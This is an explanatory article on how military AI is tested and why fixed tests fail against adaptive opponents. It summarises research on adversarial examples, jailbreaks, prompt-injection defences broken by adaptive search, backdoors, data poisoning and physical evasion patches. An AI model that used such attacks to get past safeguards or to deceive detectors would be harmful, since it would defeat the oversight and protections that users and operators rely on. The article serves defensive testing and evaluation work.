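# Testing military AI against opponents who adapt

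## How militaries test weapons and what an AI component changes

Armed forces test equipment before they buy it in quantity and before they issue it to units. Engineers, ordinary users and independent officials each run part of the testing, to help decide whether to change the design, build more, send the equipment into service or stop the project. Militaries developed these methods for guns, vehicles and aircraft, whose behaviour follows from physics and changes little from day to day. A system with an AI component can behave less predictably, and in war an enemy can watch it, learn where it fails and change tactics to make it fail more often. Such an enemy, or a tester who plays one, is an adaptive opponent.

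### The tests and the decisions they feed

The United States sets out its testing system in public law and published instructions, so it makes a clear example. Developmental testing comes first. Engineers and government test teams run it while the design is still changing, to find faults and check whether the equipment meets its specifications, such as a radio's range or the temperature at which an engine must start. The programme manager, the official responsible for the project's cost, schedule and performance, uses the results to decide what to redesign. Later, the results help inform the decision on whether the equipment is ready for operational testing.

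Operational testing checks whether typical military users, with equipment built as it will be in production, can carry out a mission under realistic combat conditions, including a simulated enemy. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the instruction that governs this work, defines operational effectiveness by how well "the unit equipped with the system" can perform its missions. Under this definition, the test covers the complete system, including its sensors, software and operators, so a good score for the AI model alone does not show whether the unit can do its job.

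The same instruction lists five kinds of operational test, which differ in how finished the equipment is and in which decision depends on the result.

| Event | What testers examine | Decision it feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Early operational assessment | Design documents, early test data, simulation results | Which risks the programme manager should reduce first |
| Operational assessment | Pre-production equipment, with trained units as far as possible | An interim programme decision, or early fielding in one theatre |
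| Initial operational test | Production-standard equipment in dedicated field tests | Full-rate production or, for software, full deployment |
| Follow-on operational test | Equipment in service, after a modification, a new threat or a drop in performance | Whether it still works well enough, and whether earlier faults are gone |
| Operational demonstration | Equipment on a faster buying route | Initial production, or a move into service or onto another route |

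Under the U.S. Code, a major weapons programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production until its initial operational test is complete. Low-rate initial production is the smallest quantity that will supply articles for operational tests, establish a production base and allow an orderly increase to the full rate. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon test office, must approve the test plan in writing beforehand. Afterwards the Director reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether it confirmed that the items are effective and suitable for combat. The manufacturer's employees may not take part in the test unless the military also plans to have them support the system in combat, and a study based only on modelling or simulation does not count as an operational test. Congress created the office in 1983,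 after M-16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed in tests, as two members recalled in an August 2026 letter that Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* quoted.

Live-fire testing measures how well a system survives enemy fire and how much damage a weapon does. In a survivability test, testers fire munitions of the kind the enemy is likely to use at a vehicle or aircraft carrying its normal load of fuel and explosives, and look first at what would have happened to the people inside. In a lethality test, they fire the new munition at a realistic target. The U.S. Code also requires these results before a programme leaves low-rate production, and testing must start early enough for engineers to correct the design. The Secretary of Defense can waive the full test if it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but must then explain to Congress how the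 department will judge survivability or lethality instead. The 2024 Department of Defense instruction also counts cyberattacks and directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, as threats that a system may have to survive.

A certification is narrower than any of these. A designated authority finds that the equipment meets one particular requirement, such as airworthiness, safety, cybersecurity or the ability to exchange data with other forces' systems. Testers supply much of the data. The finding supports permission to fly, connect to a network or go into service. An aircraft can be certified airworthy and still be useless at its mission. Static certification is a broader term for approval to field a system based on tests done once, with no duty to repeat them as the enemy changes.

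### An invented example

A hypothetical system will make the later arguments concrete. An army unit flies a small, unarmed, uncrewed helicopter a few kilometres ahead of its column to find enemy vehicles. The helicopter carries a daylight video camera, a thermal camera and a satellite-navigation receiver. Onboard software draws a box round each likely vehicle in the video and sends the image, the location and a confidence score to an operator, who decides whether to pass the report on.

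Every three months the manufacturer collects the video that units have recorded, has its staff mark the vehicles in it, retrains the software on the enlarged collection and sends out an update. The updates are meant to keep up with new terrain and new types of vehicle.

A project this small would probably be exempt from the statutory gates described above, which apply to major programmes. The live-fire law chiefly covers major systems with features that protect their users, so it would not cover a cheap aircraft with nobody aboard unless the Secretary chose to include it. The army's operational test agency, which is independent and reports to the head of the service, would still have testing to do. For a system that is not a major programme, the agency also decides how many articles to buy for testing.

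### What a learned model changes

A programmer could try to write the hypothetical helicopter's vehicle-finding software by hand, using rules about length, outline and engine heat. If the program missed a truck, an engineer could trace the mistake to a rule and correct it. This older, rule-based kind of AI gives testers only the usual difficulties of software. The US Department of Defense calls it "just software" in its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

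The invented helicopter relies on machine learning instead. Developers collect many images in which people have already marked the vehicles. The model guesses where the vehicles are in each image, and a training program measures the error and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce that error. After many rounds the model reproduces the marks fairly well. Its behaviour therefore comes from the examples and the training process, and a gap in the examples can leave it unable to find some vehicles. Computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and in general no one can point to a parameter that stands for a wheel or a warm engine.

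Testers also have no full specification to check the model against. The army can write a requirement such as "find nine vehicles in ten at two kilometres", but nobody can define a vehicle in terms of pixels, which is why developers turned to examples. Testers can compare the model's answers with the marks people made on each image, but this tells them only how the model performs on those images. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations that work with it, write in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* that there is typically no formal theory to guarantee how such a model will behave elsewhere. Mathematical methods can sometimes compute a limit on a trained model's worst error, but the Department of Defense describes their use on machine learning as still largely a research area.

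This problem is most serious between test points. Testers of physical equipment measure performance under chosen conditions and infer the rest. If an aircraft's engine runs well at 1,000 metres and at 3,000, it very likely runs well at 2,000, and where behaviour does change abruptly, as it does near the speed of sound, testers know from physics to expect it. Testers can't make the same inference for many learned models, because a very small change in the input can produce a sharply different output. Engineers call this brittleness, and the bad cases can be scattered among ordinary conditions as well as extreme ones. Suppose the invented helicopter spots a parked truck on one pass and misses it on the next, from almost the same angle. The testers may be unable to repeat the miss, because the light has shifted and they cannot recreate the same pixels.

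The Department of Defense warns that standard statistical test designs tend to overestimate how predictable a learned system is. According to its guidebook, these designs may still measure average performance, but worst-case performance calls for an adaptive search. In such a search, the tester uses each result to choose the next input, and so begins to act like an opponent.

Retraining also complicates testing, which traditionally assumes that the system tested is the same as the one in service. After each three-monthly update, the invented helicopter looks and flies the same, but its vehicle-finding model has new parameters, and test results for the previous model only partly apply.

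### Training, validation and held-out test data

A model with enough parameters can nearly memorise the examples it learns from, including their errors and coincidences, and then do badly on new ones. Testing it on those same examples can therefore overstate its performance, so developers divide their labelled images into three sets. The model learns from the training data. Developers use the validation data to compare versions and choose settings, such as the number of layers, and hold back the test data until the end.

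Developers usually set aside between 10 and 30 per cent of the data for testing, according to the Department of Defense guidebook. They often split the rest into, say, five parts, train on four, validate on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for validation. When the settings look right, they train once more on all five parts and only then use the test set. Part of the test data may go to an outside organisation so that the people who built the model never see it. This helps because developers who see the test score, adjust the model and test again are using the test data to choose the model, which in effect turns the test data into validation data.

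How developers split data between training and testing matters as much as the proportions. Video from the invented helicopter contains thirty nearly identical frames for every second of flight. If a developer assigns frames at random, the test set will hold near copies of training images, and the score will be too high. Splitting by flight, or better, by place and season, gives a more accurate score. The guidebook describes a balance that has no settled measure. Test data too similar to the training data don't show how the model handles unfamiliar conditions, but if the test data are too different, the model can fail without anyone learning much from it. When both sets come from the same unrepresentative source, an ineffective system may look effective.

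Testers also need to choose the score carefully. Suppose there are 10,000 held-out images from the invented helicopter, of which 500 show one vehicle each. The model reports a vehicle in 500 images and is right in 450. Its recall, the share of real vehicles it finds, is 450 out of 500, or 90 per cent. Its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is also 90 per cent. Its accuracy, the share of all images it gets right, is 99 per cent, but that figure is less informative because a model that never reported a vehicle would score 95 per cent.

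All three numbers are averages over images chosen in advance. A held-out test is a fixed test, meaning that testers set its cases beforehand and the cases do not change in response to the system under test. It gives a fair estimate of performance on new cases from the same source, but it does not measure performance when an enemy deliberately changes that source.

### Natural and deliberate difficulty

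Some of the problems a system meets in the field arise without anyone intending them. Rain blurs the invented helicopter's video, dust scratches the lens, the thermal camera loses sensitivity with age, and a warm evening leaves engines and rocks at the same temperature. These conditions can be severe, and a model trained on clean images may perform poorly in them. But weather does not react to the helicopter, so testers can look up how often it rains in a region, test in the rain, and weight the result by that frequency in the average.

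An opponent can deliberately make a weapon's task harder. If enemy drivers notice that the helicopter misses trucks under netting, they will put netting on their trucks, and a condition that was rare in the test data will become the usual one. Kapusta and colleagues discuss sensor wear and shifts in the input data as forms of drift, and deal separately with inputs that an adversary crafts to deceive a model. The 2024 Department of Defense instruction similarly distinguishes a *congested* environment, where crowding by military and civilian systems increases unintentional interference, from a *contested* one, where enemy activity detects, disrupts or deceives friendly forces.

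Natural conditions and enemy action can have the same physical effect. Fog and a smoke screen both hide a vehicle, and the helicopter can lose satellite navigation to a crowded radio spectrum or to a jammer. But fog arrives without regard to the mission, whereas a competent enemy lays smoke when and where it does the most harm and stops if it does no good. A tester who treats smoke like weather and schedules it for a tenth of the flights tests the optics, but not how the weapon performs against an enemy who chooses when to use smoke. American operational tests must include both natural conditions and representative threats, but a threat in a test can still follow a timetable.

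### Who plays the enemy

A red team is a group that plays the adversary to find weaknesses. Its members attack a system, network or plan by whatever means the rules of the test allow, then report what worked. An AI red team does this to the AI parts of a system, including its sensors, data and retraining pipeline.

An opposing force is a military unit that plays the enemy in field exercises. It uses real soldiers and vehicles on real ground against the unit being trained or tested, so it can reveal problems with the equipment and with how people use it.

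A wargame is a simulated conflict in which people make the decisions for opposing sides, on a map or at a computer, without moving real forces. It is a cheap way to explore how commanders might use a new system and how an enemy might respond, but it cannot measure technical performance, such as whether a camera can detect a truck.

Exercises and wargames vary in how much freedom the enemy side has. Suppose a helicopter is looking for enemy trucks. In a scripted exercise, the trucks take the agreed road at the agreed hour, whatever the helicopter does. In free play, the enemy side chooses its own actions and may win, so its commander can find out what the helicopter reported yesterday and park the trucks somewhere else.

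## Why passing a fixed test does not protect against an enemy who adapts

A fixed test covers cases the testers chose, but an enemy can change the cases the system faces. Two formulas show how this affects the result, and a numerical example shows how large the effect can be.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

Testers begin by giving each outcome a loss, a number that records how bad it was. For the invented helicopter, the loss could be 1 when the software misses a vehicle and 0 when it finds one. The average loss is then the failure rate:

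```
A(f) = E[ L(f(x), y) ]     with (x, y) drawn from P
```

The system under test is f. A situation it meets, such as a particular truck seen from a particular angle at dusk, is x, and the correct answer in that situation is y. The system's own answer is f(x), and L compares it with y to give the loss. P is a probability distribution that gives how often each situation occurs, and E is the expected value, an average weighted by those frequencies. Nobody can calculate A(f) exactly, because nobody can list every situation. Testers instead estimate it by averaging the losses on cases drawn from P. The more cases they draw, the closer the estimate tends to come to A(f).

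An opponent replaces P with something worse. The loss to expect is then:

```
W(f) = max over Q in U of E[ L(f(x), y) ]     with (x, y) drawn from Q
```

Q is another distribution over situations. U is the set of all distributions the opponent could bring about with the equipment, knowledge and time available, and "max" picks the one with the highest average loss. The opponent can always leave things as they are, so P belongs to U, and W(f) is at least as large as A(f). How much larger depends on U. Testers describe U in a threat model, which states what the opponent wants, knows, can reach and has the resources to do. Without a threat model, they cannot say anything definite about W(f).

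A low average failure rate in testing does limit the worst case if the enemy has limited influence. If the enemy can make any situation at most k times as common as it was in the test, the failure rate can rise at most k-fold. A system that fails in 0.1 per cent of test cases would fail in at most 2 per cent if k were 20, but could fail every time if k were 1,000. The enemy may also create situations that were not in the test, such as a new kind of netting. No value of k covers those, so the average does not limit the worst case when they can occur.

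### What 300 passes show

Suppose the army runs 300 trials of a much improved version of the hypothetical helicopter. For each trial, testers randomly pick the vehicle, place, season and hour from the conditions they expect in service. The software finds the vehicle every time.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing one trial is 1 − p, and the chance of passing all 300 is (1 − p)^300. That chance is 0.05 when p is about 0.0099 and smaller when p is higher, so after 300 passes testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. When a system passes all of n trials, 3 divided by n gives nearly the same limit.

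A perfect score in 300 random trials is a good result against weather and bad luck. But suppose the model has a blind spot for trucks parked tight against a barn wall, and such trucks make up 0.1 per cent of the expected conditions. The chance that the 300 trials include none of them is 0.999^300, or about 74 per cent, in which case the model could get a perfect score without the testers discovering the blind spot. They would need about 3,000 trials for a 95 per cent chance of encountering it even once, and about 30,000 if it were ten times rarer.

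Enemy drivers who notice the blind spot can park beside barns on purpose. If they do this with half their trucks, the helicopter misses at least half the trucks, and if they do it with all of them, it finds none. The model is the same one that passed the test, and the testers' 1 per cent limit was correct for the conditions they sampled.

The calculation also overstates the evidence from the test, because it treats the 300 trials as independent. Flights over one range in one week share the same ground, light and vehicles, so testers learn less from them than from 300 flights under varied conditions. Confidence is even harder to calculate for a red team's results, because a red team does not pick its cases at random.

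### Choosing cases, answering defences and leaked tests

The barn example involves only selection. The weakness already existed when the system was tested, and the enemy made a rare case common. Testers could in principle have found the weakness first by searching for failures instead of sampling cases.

Searching once is not enough if the enemy also reacts to repairs. Suppose the army learns about the barns, adds a thousand pictures of trucks beside barns to the training data, and adds some more to the fixed test. The retrained model passes, but this shows only that the old trick no longer works. The enemy's drivers find that barns have stopped working and try something else. Researchers call an attack adaptive if it is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study of testing in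 the US Air Force, describes the same problem in published research, where defences built to stop known attacks are not effective against new ones.

Test cases can also leak into the training data, for instance when both come from the same public source. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem in civilian AI, where developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with published rankings. It adds that tuning a model to climb the rankings can make it less robust in real use.

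In military testing, data may also leak to the enemy. The National Academies warn that an enemy who has merely seen the training and test data can use them to find ways to make the system fail in service, even if it performed properly in developmental and operational tests. An enemy who can alter the test data may be able to keep an important scenario from being tested properly. Secrecy therefore helps with leaks, but not with barns, which drivers can discover without seeing any test data.

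### Thirteen defences for image and speech models

Computer scientists have often measured the gap between fixed and adaptive testing, because they publish defences and then try to break one another's. Much of this work concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. The developers of a defence report how accurate the model remains on altered inputs, and other researchers then try stronger attacks.

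In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-evaluated thirteen defences from papers recently accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences. Twelve protected image classifiers and one protected speech recognition. The team chose defences that illustrated different ideas and reported results for every one it initially selected. It tested each defence only against the kind of attack its developers claimed it could withstand. The attacker knew everything about the model and, for most of the image defences, could change the picture only within a numerical limit, often about 3 per cent of the brightness range for each pixel.

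All thirteen did worse than their developers had reported. These six results come from a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories:

| Defence | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy found by Tramèr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping only the strongest signals in each layer of the network | 50% | 0.16% |
| Several networks whose answers together spell out a code | 57% | under 5% |
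| Several networks trained to differ from one another | 48.4% | 0% |
| Dropping pixels at random and rebuilding the image | 50% | 32% |
| Blending the input with other images and averaging the answers | about 57% | 43.9% |
| A separate detector for each category | 55% | 37% |

Most of the original developers had considered the problem. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences that developers tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But many of those tests were weak. Some developers reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. For the networks trained to differ from one another, most of the fall from 48.4 per cent came from running a standard attack with more effort than the developers had.

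The blending defence shows how a model's measured accuracy depends on the attack used to test it. The model kept 63.4 per cent accuracy against an attacker who didn't know about the defence, and about 57 per cent against an adaptive attack designed by its developers. A better adaptive attack cut accuracy to 43.9 per cent, while the same model without blending scored 42.5 per cent, so almost all of the defence's apparent benefit had come from weak testing.

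Some of the defences kept part of their accuracy. The model that dropped and rebuilt pixels was still 32 per cent accurate under attack, but it had also had adversarial training, in which developers attack a model while training it and teach it to answer the altered inputs correctly. The same type of network reaches 40 per cent or more with adversarial training alone, so dropping and rebuilding pixels had probably made the model less accurate under attack. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) counts adversarial training among the few defences that have kept any advantage under this kind of testing. It also credits the 2020 guidelines with greatly reducing the number of poor defences that attract attention.

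Tramèr and colleagues end with an informal "no-free-lunch-theorem": for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but is still not robust. A defence can likewise stop every known attack on a list, however long, and still fail against the next one, so they treat tests against old attacks only as a sanity check.

The thirteen results may not reflect the failure rate of defences in general, because the researchers chose the defences for variety rather than at random. But the developers of twelve of the thirteen confirmed that the new evaluations were accurate, so there is little dispute about the findings themselves.

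### Twelve defences for language models

Five years later, some of the same researchers did a similar study of two threats to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI assistants. In a jailbreak, the user gets a model to produce material that its developer has tried to block. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in something the model will read, such as an email, to make the model act against its user.

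*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences of four types. Some add instructions to the model's input, some train the model on known attacks, some use a separate filter to detect attacks, and some rely on a check that the attacker is assumed not to know about. Most of the developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. They had generally tested their defences with either a fixed collection of known attacks or a general-purpose automated attack with a small computing budget.

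The new attacks came from three kinds of automated search and from a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In each case, the attackers repeatedly tried something, saw how the defended system responded, and revised what worked best. This let them learn from the system's answers, which a fixed collection of attacks does not allow. The new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve defences.

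Part of the study used a benchmark in which an assistant handles email, calendars, travel and workplace messages. The researchers ran the benchmark's own fixed attack and then an automated adaptive search, with and without each defence. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against two commercial models.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
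|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Marking trusted text (Spotlighting) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Repeating the user's request (Prompt Sandwiching) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Filter (PromptGuard) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Filter (PIGuard) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Running the task twice and comparing (MELON) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini is the clearest example of the problem. The fixed attack never worked on it, even with no defence. A tester who had only that attack would have given every version a perfect score and could not have told a useful defence from a useless one. The adaptive search beat the undefended model in 75 per cent of cases, and in half of those it needed at most 58 attempts.

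Knowing how the defence worked helped the attacker. Against MELON on a third model, the search succeeded in 76 per cent of cases without information about the defence, and in 95 per cent when Nasr and colleagues gave it a full description. MELON depends partly on the attacker not knowing one detail of its check, but the 76 per cent success rate suggests that keeping this detail secret would not have helped much.

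As a group, human attackers did better than the automated search. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search, with up to 800 attempts, succeeded in 69 per cent. But many people tried each scenario, and the search had only one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the search.

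The contest also shows how misleading an average over attempts can be. Only 0.2 or 0.3 per cent of entries, depending on the model's settings, worked against GPT-5 Mini protected by Prompt Sandwiching. That low rate overstates the protection, because contestants could discard the failures and keep the entry that worked.

The researchers left out designs in which the assistant fixes its whole plan before it reads any untrusted material, because their attack was bound to fail against such designs in most of the chosen scenarios. These designs suit only some tasks and make the assistant less useful. Still, they show that a defence can hold against an adaptive attacker by blocking the route the attacker needs, rather than by learning to recognise attacks.

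### How far the results apply to military systems

The formulas apply to any system that an opponent can influence, but the percentages are harder to generalize because the researchers gave their attackers advantages that an enemy in the field may not have.

One advantage is access, since the attacker had complete knowledge of the model for all the image and speech defences in the 2020 study. The National Academies regard attacks that need unimpeded access to a model as unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems with ordinary security protections. This is the best argument for discounting the academic results, but the same chapter lists several ways around limited access. An enemy might break in through a conventional cyberattack, develop an attack on a similar, more accessible model and use it on the real one, or alter the scene in front of the sensor, which requires no access to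 the model. Tramèr and colleagues write that even the best attacks developed on another model typically succeed less than half the time.

Feedback is probably the larger difference. The language-model attackers saw the system's response after each attempt and could immediately retry, up to 800 times. An enemy driver who parks beside a barn may wait days to learn whether it helped, and even then may not know whether the helicopter missed the truck or the operator ignored the report. Each attempt also puts a truck at risk. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. In a war, the time and effort required matter a great deal, because a weakness that takes the enemy a year to find may be acceptable in equipment the army plans to update every three months.

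Physical attacks are less precise than digital ones, because an enemy cannot set individual pixels on someone else's camera, but even crude ones can work. US Marines have evaded a detection robot with simple tricks. The attacker does not need superior skill either, since a Go-playing program stronger than any human has lost to a weak opponent trained to beat it.

Operators also complicate the comparison, because academic studies mostly score a model or a model with a filter, whereas the army cares about how the unit performs with its equipment. A soldier watching the hypothetical helicopter's video might notice a truck that the software missed, or might stop looking because the software is usually right. The National Academies found that the effect of adversarial attacks on humans and AI working together is not well understood. They also judged the benchmark data used in this research inadequate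 for simulating operational attacks, which could make the published figures too high or too low for a military system.

So a result like "90 per cent of attacks succeeded" does not predict how often attacks on a drone's camera would succeed. The developers' mistake in testing is more likely to carry over to military systems. In both studies, capable developers tested their own work against known or weak attacks, publicly reported good results, and turned out to be wrong by wide margins when someone tried harder to break it. Nothing about military procurement makes that mistake less likely, and secrecy gives fewer outsiders the chance to find it.

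### What fixed tests are good for

Fixed tests remain worth running, partly because they are quick and easy to repeat. Once people have labeled the 10,000 images in the invented helicopter's test set, the army can run a new model on them overnight, as often as it likes. Free play in the field takes troops, vehicles, fuel and weeks of planning, and no two runs are the same.

Because the cases stay the same, testers can also compare two versions of a model directly. Suppose the old model finds 450 of the 500 vehicles in the set and the new one finds 455. Checking the images one by one shows that the new model finds 35 vehicles the old one missed, but misses 30 the old one found. If most of those 30 are trucks in snow, the update has made the model worse at finding them, which engineers call a regression, and the army can hold the update back. If a live opponent changed tactics between the two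 tests, it would be much harder to tell whether the model or the enemy had caused the difference in results.

A fixed test is also informative when a system fails it. If a model does badly against known attacks or in ordinary rain, testers don't need to pay a red team to show that it is weak. For this reason, Tramèr and colleagues recommend keeping some non-adaptive tests in an appendix. When a red team finds a new weakness, testers can add it to the fixed set so that a later update doesn't reintroduce it unnoticed.

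Fixed tests will also catch some deliberate attacks. The National Academies point out that if an enemy has corrupted training data in a way that lowers overall performance, a test on clean held-out images can reveal the drop. In a backdoor attack, however, the enemy plants examples in the training data so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears, such as a certain marking on a vehicle. Testers can't try every possible trigger, so a model with a backdoor may pass every fixed test. The chapter therefore recommends making such attacks hard to carry out and monitoring the model for failures while it is in use.

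Finally, some opponents are unskilled. Nasr and colleagues concluded that filters were worth having as one part of a defence because they stop unsophisticated attackers, even though determined ones got through. Defences against known tricks are likewise useful to a military system facing a militia with little time and no technical staff. A test using last year's tricks may come close to measuring what matters against such an enemy.

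### Guarantees that hold inside a bound

Another reply to this argument is certified robustness, a mathematical proof that no attack of a certain kind will change a model's answer, however clever or persistent the attacker is. The usual guarantee covers one image at a time. For a given image x, the model gives the same answer for every altered image x + d, as long as the alteration d is no larger than a limit ε (epsilon). A common measure of size is the largest change to any single pixel.

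Certified robustness comes much closer to worst-case testing than a held-out score does, but part of it is still an average. The loss that engineers try to bound is:

```
R(f) = E[ max over d of L(f(x + d), y) ]     with (x, y) drawn from P, and d no larger than ε
```

The symbols f, L, x, y, E and P mean what they did before. The attacker picks the worst alteration inside the brackets, but the average still runs over pictures drawn from P, the testers' own distribution. A certificate for a picture of a truck in an open field covers small changes to that picture. It doesn't cover the entirely different picture that results if the driver moves the truck to a barn.

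The limit on d also restricts the guarantee to changes that enemies rarely make. With ε at 3 per cent of the brightness range, the guarantee covers precise adjustments to every pixel, which nobody on the ground could make. It doesn't cover a net thrown over the same truck, which changes thousands of pixels by far more than 3 per cent. Small limits made sense for researchers who wanted the altered picture to look unchanged to a person. A driver hiding a truck doesn't need that, because a person may never see the picture if the software doesn't flag it.

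Raising the limit makes it harder for engineers to prove anything about a defence, and at some point the change alters the correct answer. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits, where changing 25 pixels is enough to make people read some digits differently. Yet the developers of one defence, which had no proof, claimed more than 75 per cent accuracy with 55 pixels changed. The number of pixels changed is a poor measure of whether a digit is still the same digit, and it would be no better for images of trucks.

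Attackers can also make alterations that exceed a defence's certified limit but are still invisible to people. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes how Ghiasi and colleagues did this to defences of this type. The defended model gave the wrong answer, along with a false certificate that the answer was safe. The proof behind the defence was correct, but it covered only alterations within the limit.

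According to the National Academies, the available methods of proof worked only in rather restricted cases, tended to lower ordinary performance and often needed a great deal of computation. The Academies saw progress in work by Salman and colleagues, whose method can guarantee that an image classifier's answer will stay the same however an attacker alters the image, provided the changes stay within one connected patch of limited size. This is closer to what an enemy could do with paint or a panel. For the invented helicopter, such a guarantee could cover a truck with a small painted board on its roof, but not one with two boards at opposite ends or one under a net.

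## Choosing which enemy to test against

An enemy who adapts might be a few soldiers with nets or a government laboratory with a copy of the software. No programme has time to test against every possible enemy, so testers choose a few and write down what each one can do. That choice can decide the result, because a system that works well against soldiers with nets may fail every time against the laboratory.

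### Writing a threat model

A threat model, which fixes U in the worst-case formula, has entries for the opponent's aim, knowledge, access, budget and time.

The enemy's aim has to be specific enough to test. An enemy hiding one missile launcher needs the hypothetical helicopter to miss it on every pass. An enemy who wants to exhaust the operator needs a stream of false reports, perhaps from plywood trucks. Testers who count only missed vehicles wouldn't notice that the trucks were causing false reports.

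Researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the system. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge, including the training data, the model's architecture (how its layers fit together) and any defences. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model, but may be able to send it inputs and see its answers. A gray-box attacker falls in between and might, for example, know the architecture but not the parameters (weights).

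Access is what the opponent can change. An enemy driver can change only the input, meaning the scene in front of the camera. Other opponents might be able to alter the sensors, the store of images the manufacturer uses for retraining, or the weights. Access and knowledge don't always go together. The driver can rearrange the scene while knowing nothing about the model, and an analyst may have a copy of the weights but no way to put anything in front of a helicopter.

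Budget and time determine how many attempts the opponent gets. A driver gets roughly one per flight, while a laboratory with a copy of the model can try a million variations. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) recommend estimating the resources the enemy would need for an attack and the resources the defender would need to counter it. An attack that takes a year to prepare and an afternoon to counter deserves less of the testers' time than one that needs only a roll of netting.

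### Evasion, poisoning, extraction and interference

In an evasion attack, the opponent changes the input to a trained model, using an adversarial example or something as simple as a net over a truck. Much of the research concerns adversarial patches, which are printed patterns optimised by computer to make a model err.

Data poisoning means corrupting the training data, and backdoor attacks are one form of it. The hypothetical helicopter is exposed to this because its manufacturer retrains the model on video from the field. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a call for proposals from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, gives a similar example. An attacker who gets into the data store could make a model perform badly in one environment while it still performs well on test ranges. The enemy may not even need to break in, and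 the National Academies want red teams to study opponents who influence training through camouflage and concealment alone. If the helicopter manufacturer's staff overlook trucks under nets when they label the video, the next model learns to treat netting as empty ground.

Extraction means obtaining information about the model, such as its architecture or weights, by querying it repeatedly or copying it from the equipment. This does no damage by itself, but it can turn a black-box attacker into a white-box one.

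Sensor interference, such as jamming a receiver or dazzling a camera, corrupts the data before the model receives it. If the satellite-navigation signal were false, the helicopter's vehicle-finding software would still detect trucks correctly, but every truck would appear in the wrong place on the map.

Opponents can combine these methods, and they may get in through ordinary hacking. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites research that, once an attacker has network access, cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematically designed inputs. The National Academies likewise judged that the most likely risks come through cyber access.

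### Laboratory results as an upper bound

DARPA's call for proposals distinguishes an attack's effect on the model from its vector, the means of delivering it. DARPA argues that most published work demonstrates the effect but only assumes that an attacker could deliver it. Researchers typically give themselves the model's weights and "pristine control" of its inputs, then report how often the model fails. On a battlefield, the camera and the target both move, the light changes, and the attacker must first obtain the weights. DARPA therefore treats the published success rates as a large upper bound and considers it an open question whether real attacks come close. Its programme page, *SABER*, describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown".

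That is a narrower claim than "the risk is low". A rate measured in the laboratory may well be an upper limit for the same attack on the same model in the field, but it does not limit what a different attack could do. Studies that assume the attacker already has the model's weights also leave out the break-in needed to get them.

### What RAND found in 2022

Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how much the missing conditions matter. They imagined an American force using AI to search camera and radar images and intercepted radio traffic for one valuable enemy asset, and asked whether the enemy could hide it from the software.

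The team first tested the value of secrecy by training a simple image classifier, which was 73 per cent accurate on a standard set of small photographs, and attacking it with five different levels of knowledge.

| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
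| None of these | 18% |

Attackers without the weights made their altered images using a substitute model, and those images usually fooled the target too. Keeping every detail secret therefore lowered the attackers' success rate by only ten percentage points. However, the attackers could change every pixel, and the researchers warn that a model this small only illustrates the pattern.

For a more realistic trial, the researchers filmed a Jeep in the desert from a drone at heights up to about 120 metres, with and without printed patches. They gave the attacker full knowledge of three vehicle detectors. Adding patches to the images digitally cut detection almost to zero. Printed patches could disrupt the detectors at low altitude, in one case causing the software to detect the Jeep as two objects, but they stopped working above roughly 30 metres because the camera could no longer resolve the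 pattern. The researchers estimated that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work against surveillance aircraft, which fly much farther away.

Cruder methods often did as well as adversarial attacks or better. Against software that identifies speakers by voice, a well-known adversarial attack cut accuracy from 82 to 70 per cent. Adding static cut it to 56 per cent, and slightly reducing the recording's sampling rate cut it to 32 per cent. This comparison somewhat favours the crude methods, because the RAND team used an adversarial attack designed for transcription software. In simulated radar images, a cheap metal reflector on each vehicle cut the detector's score from 57 to 32, but retraining restored it to 56.

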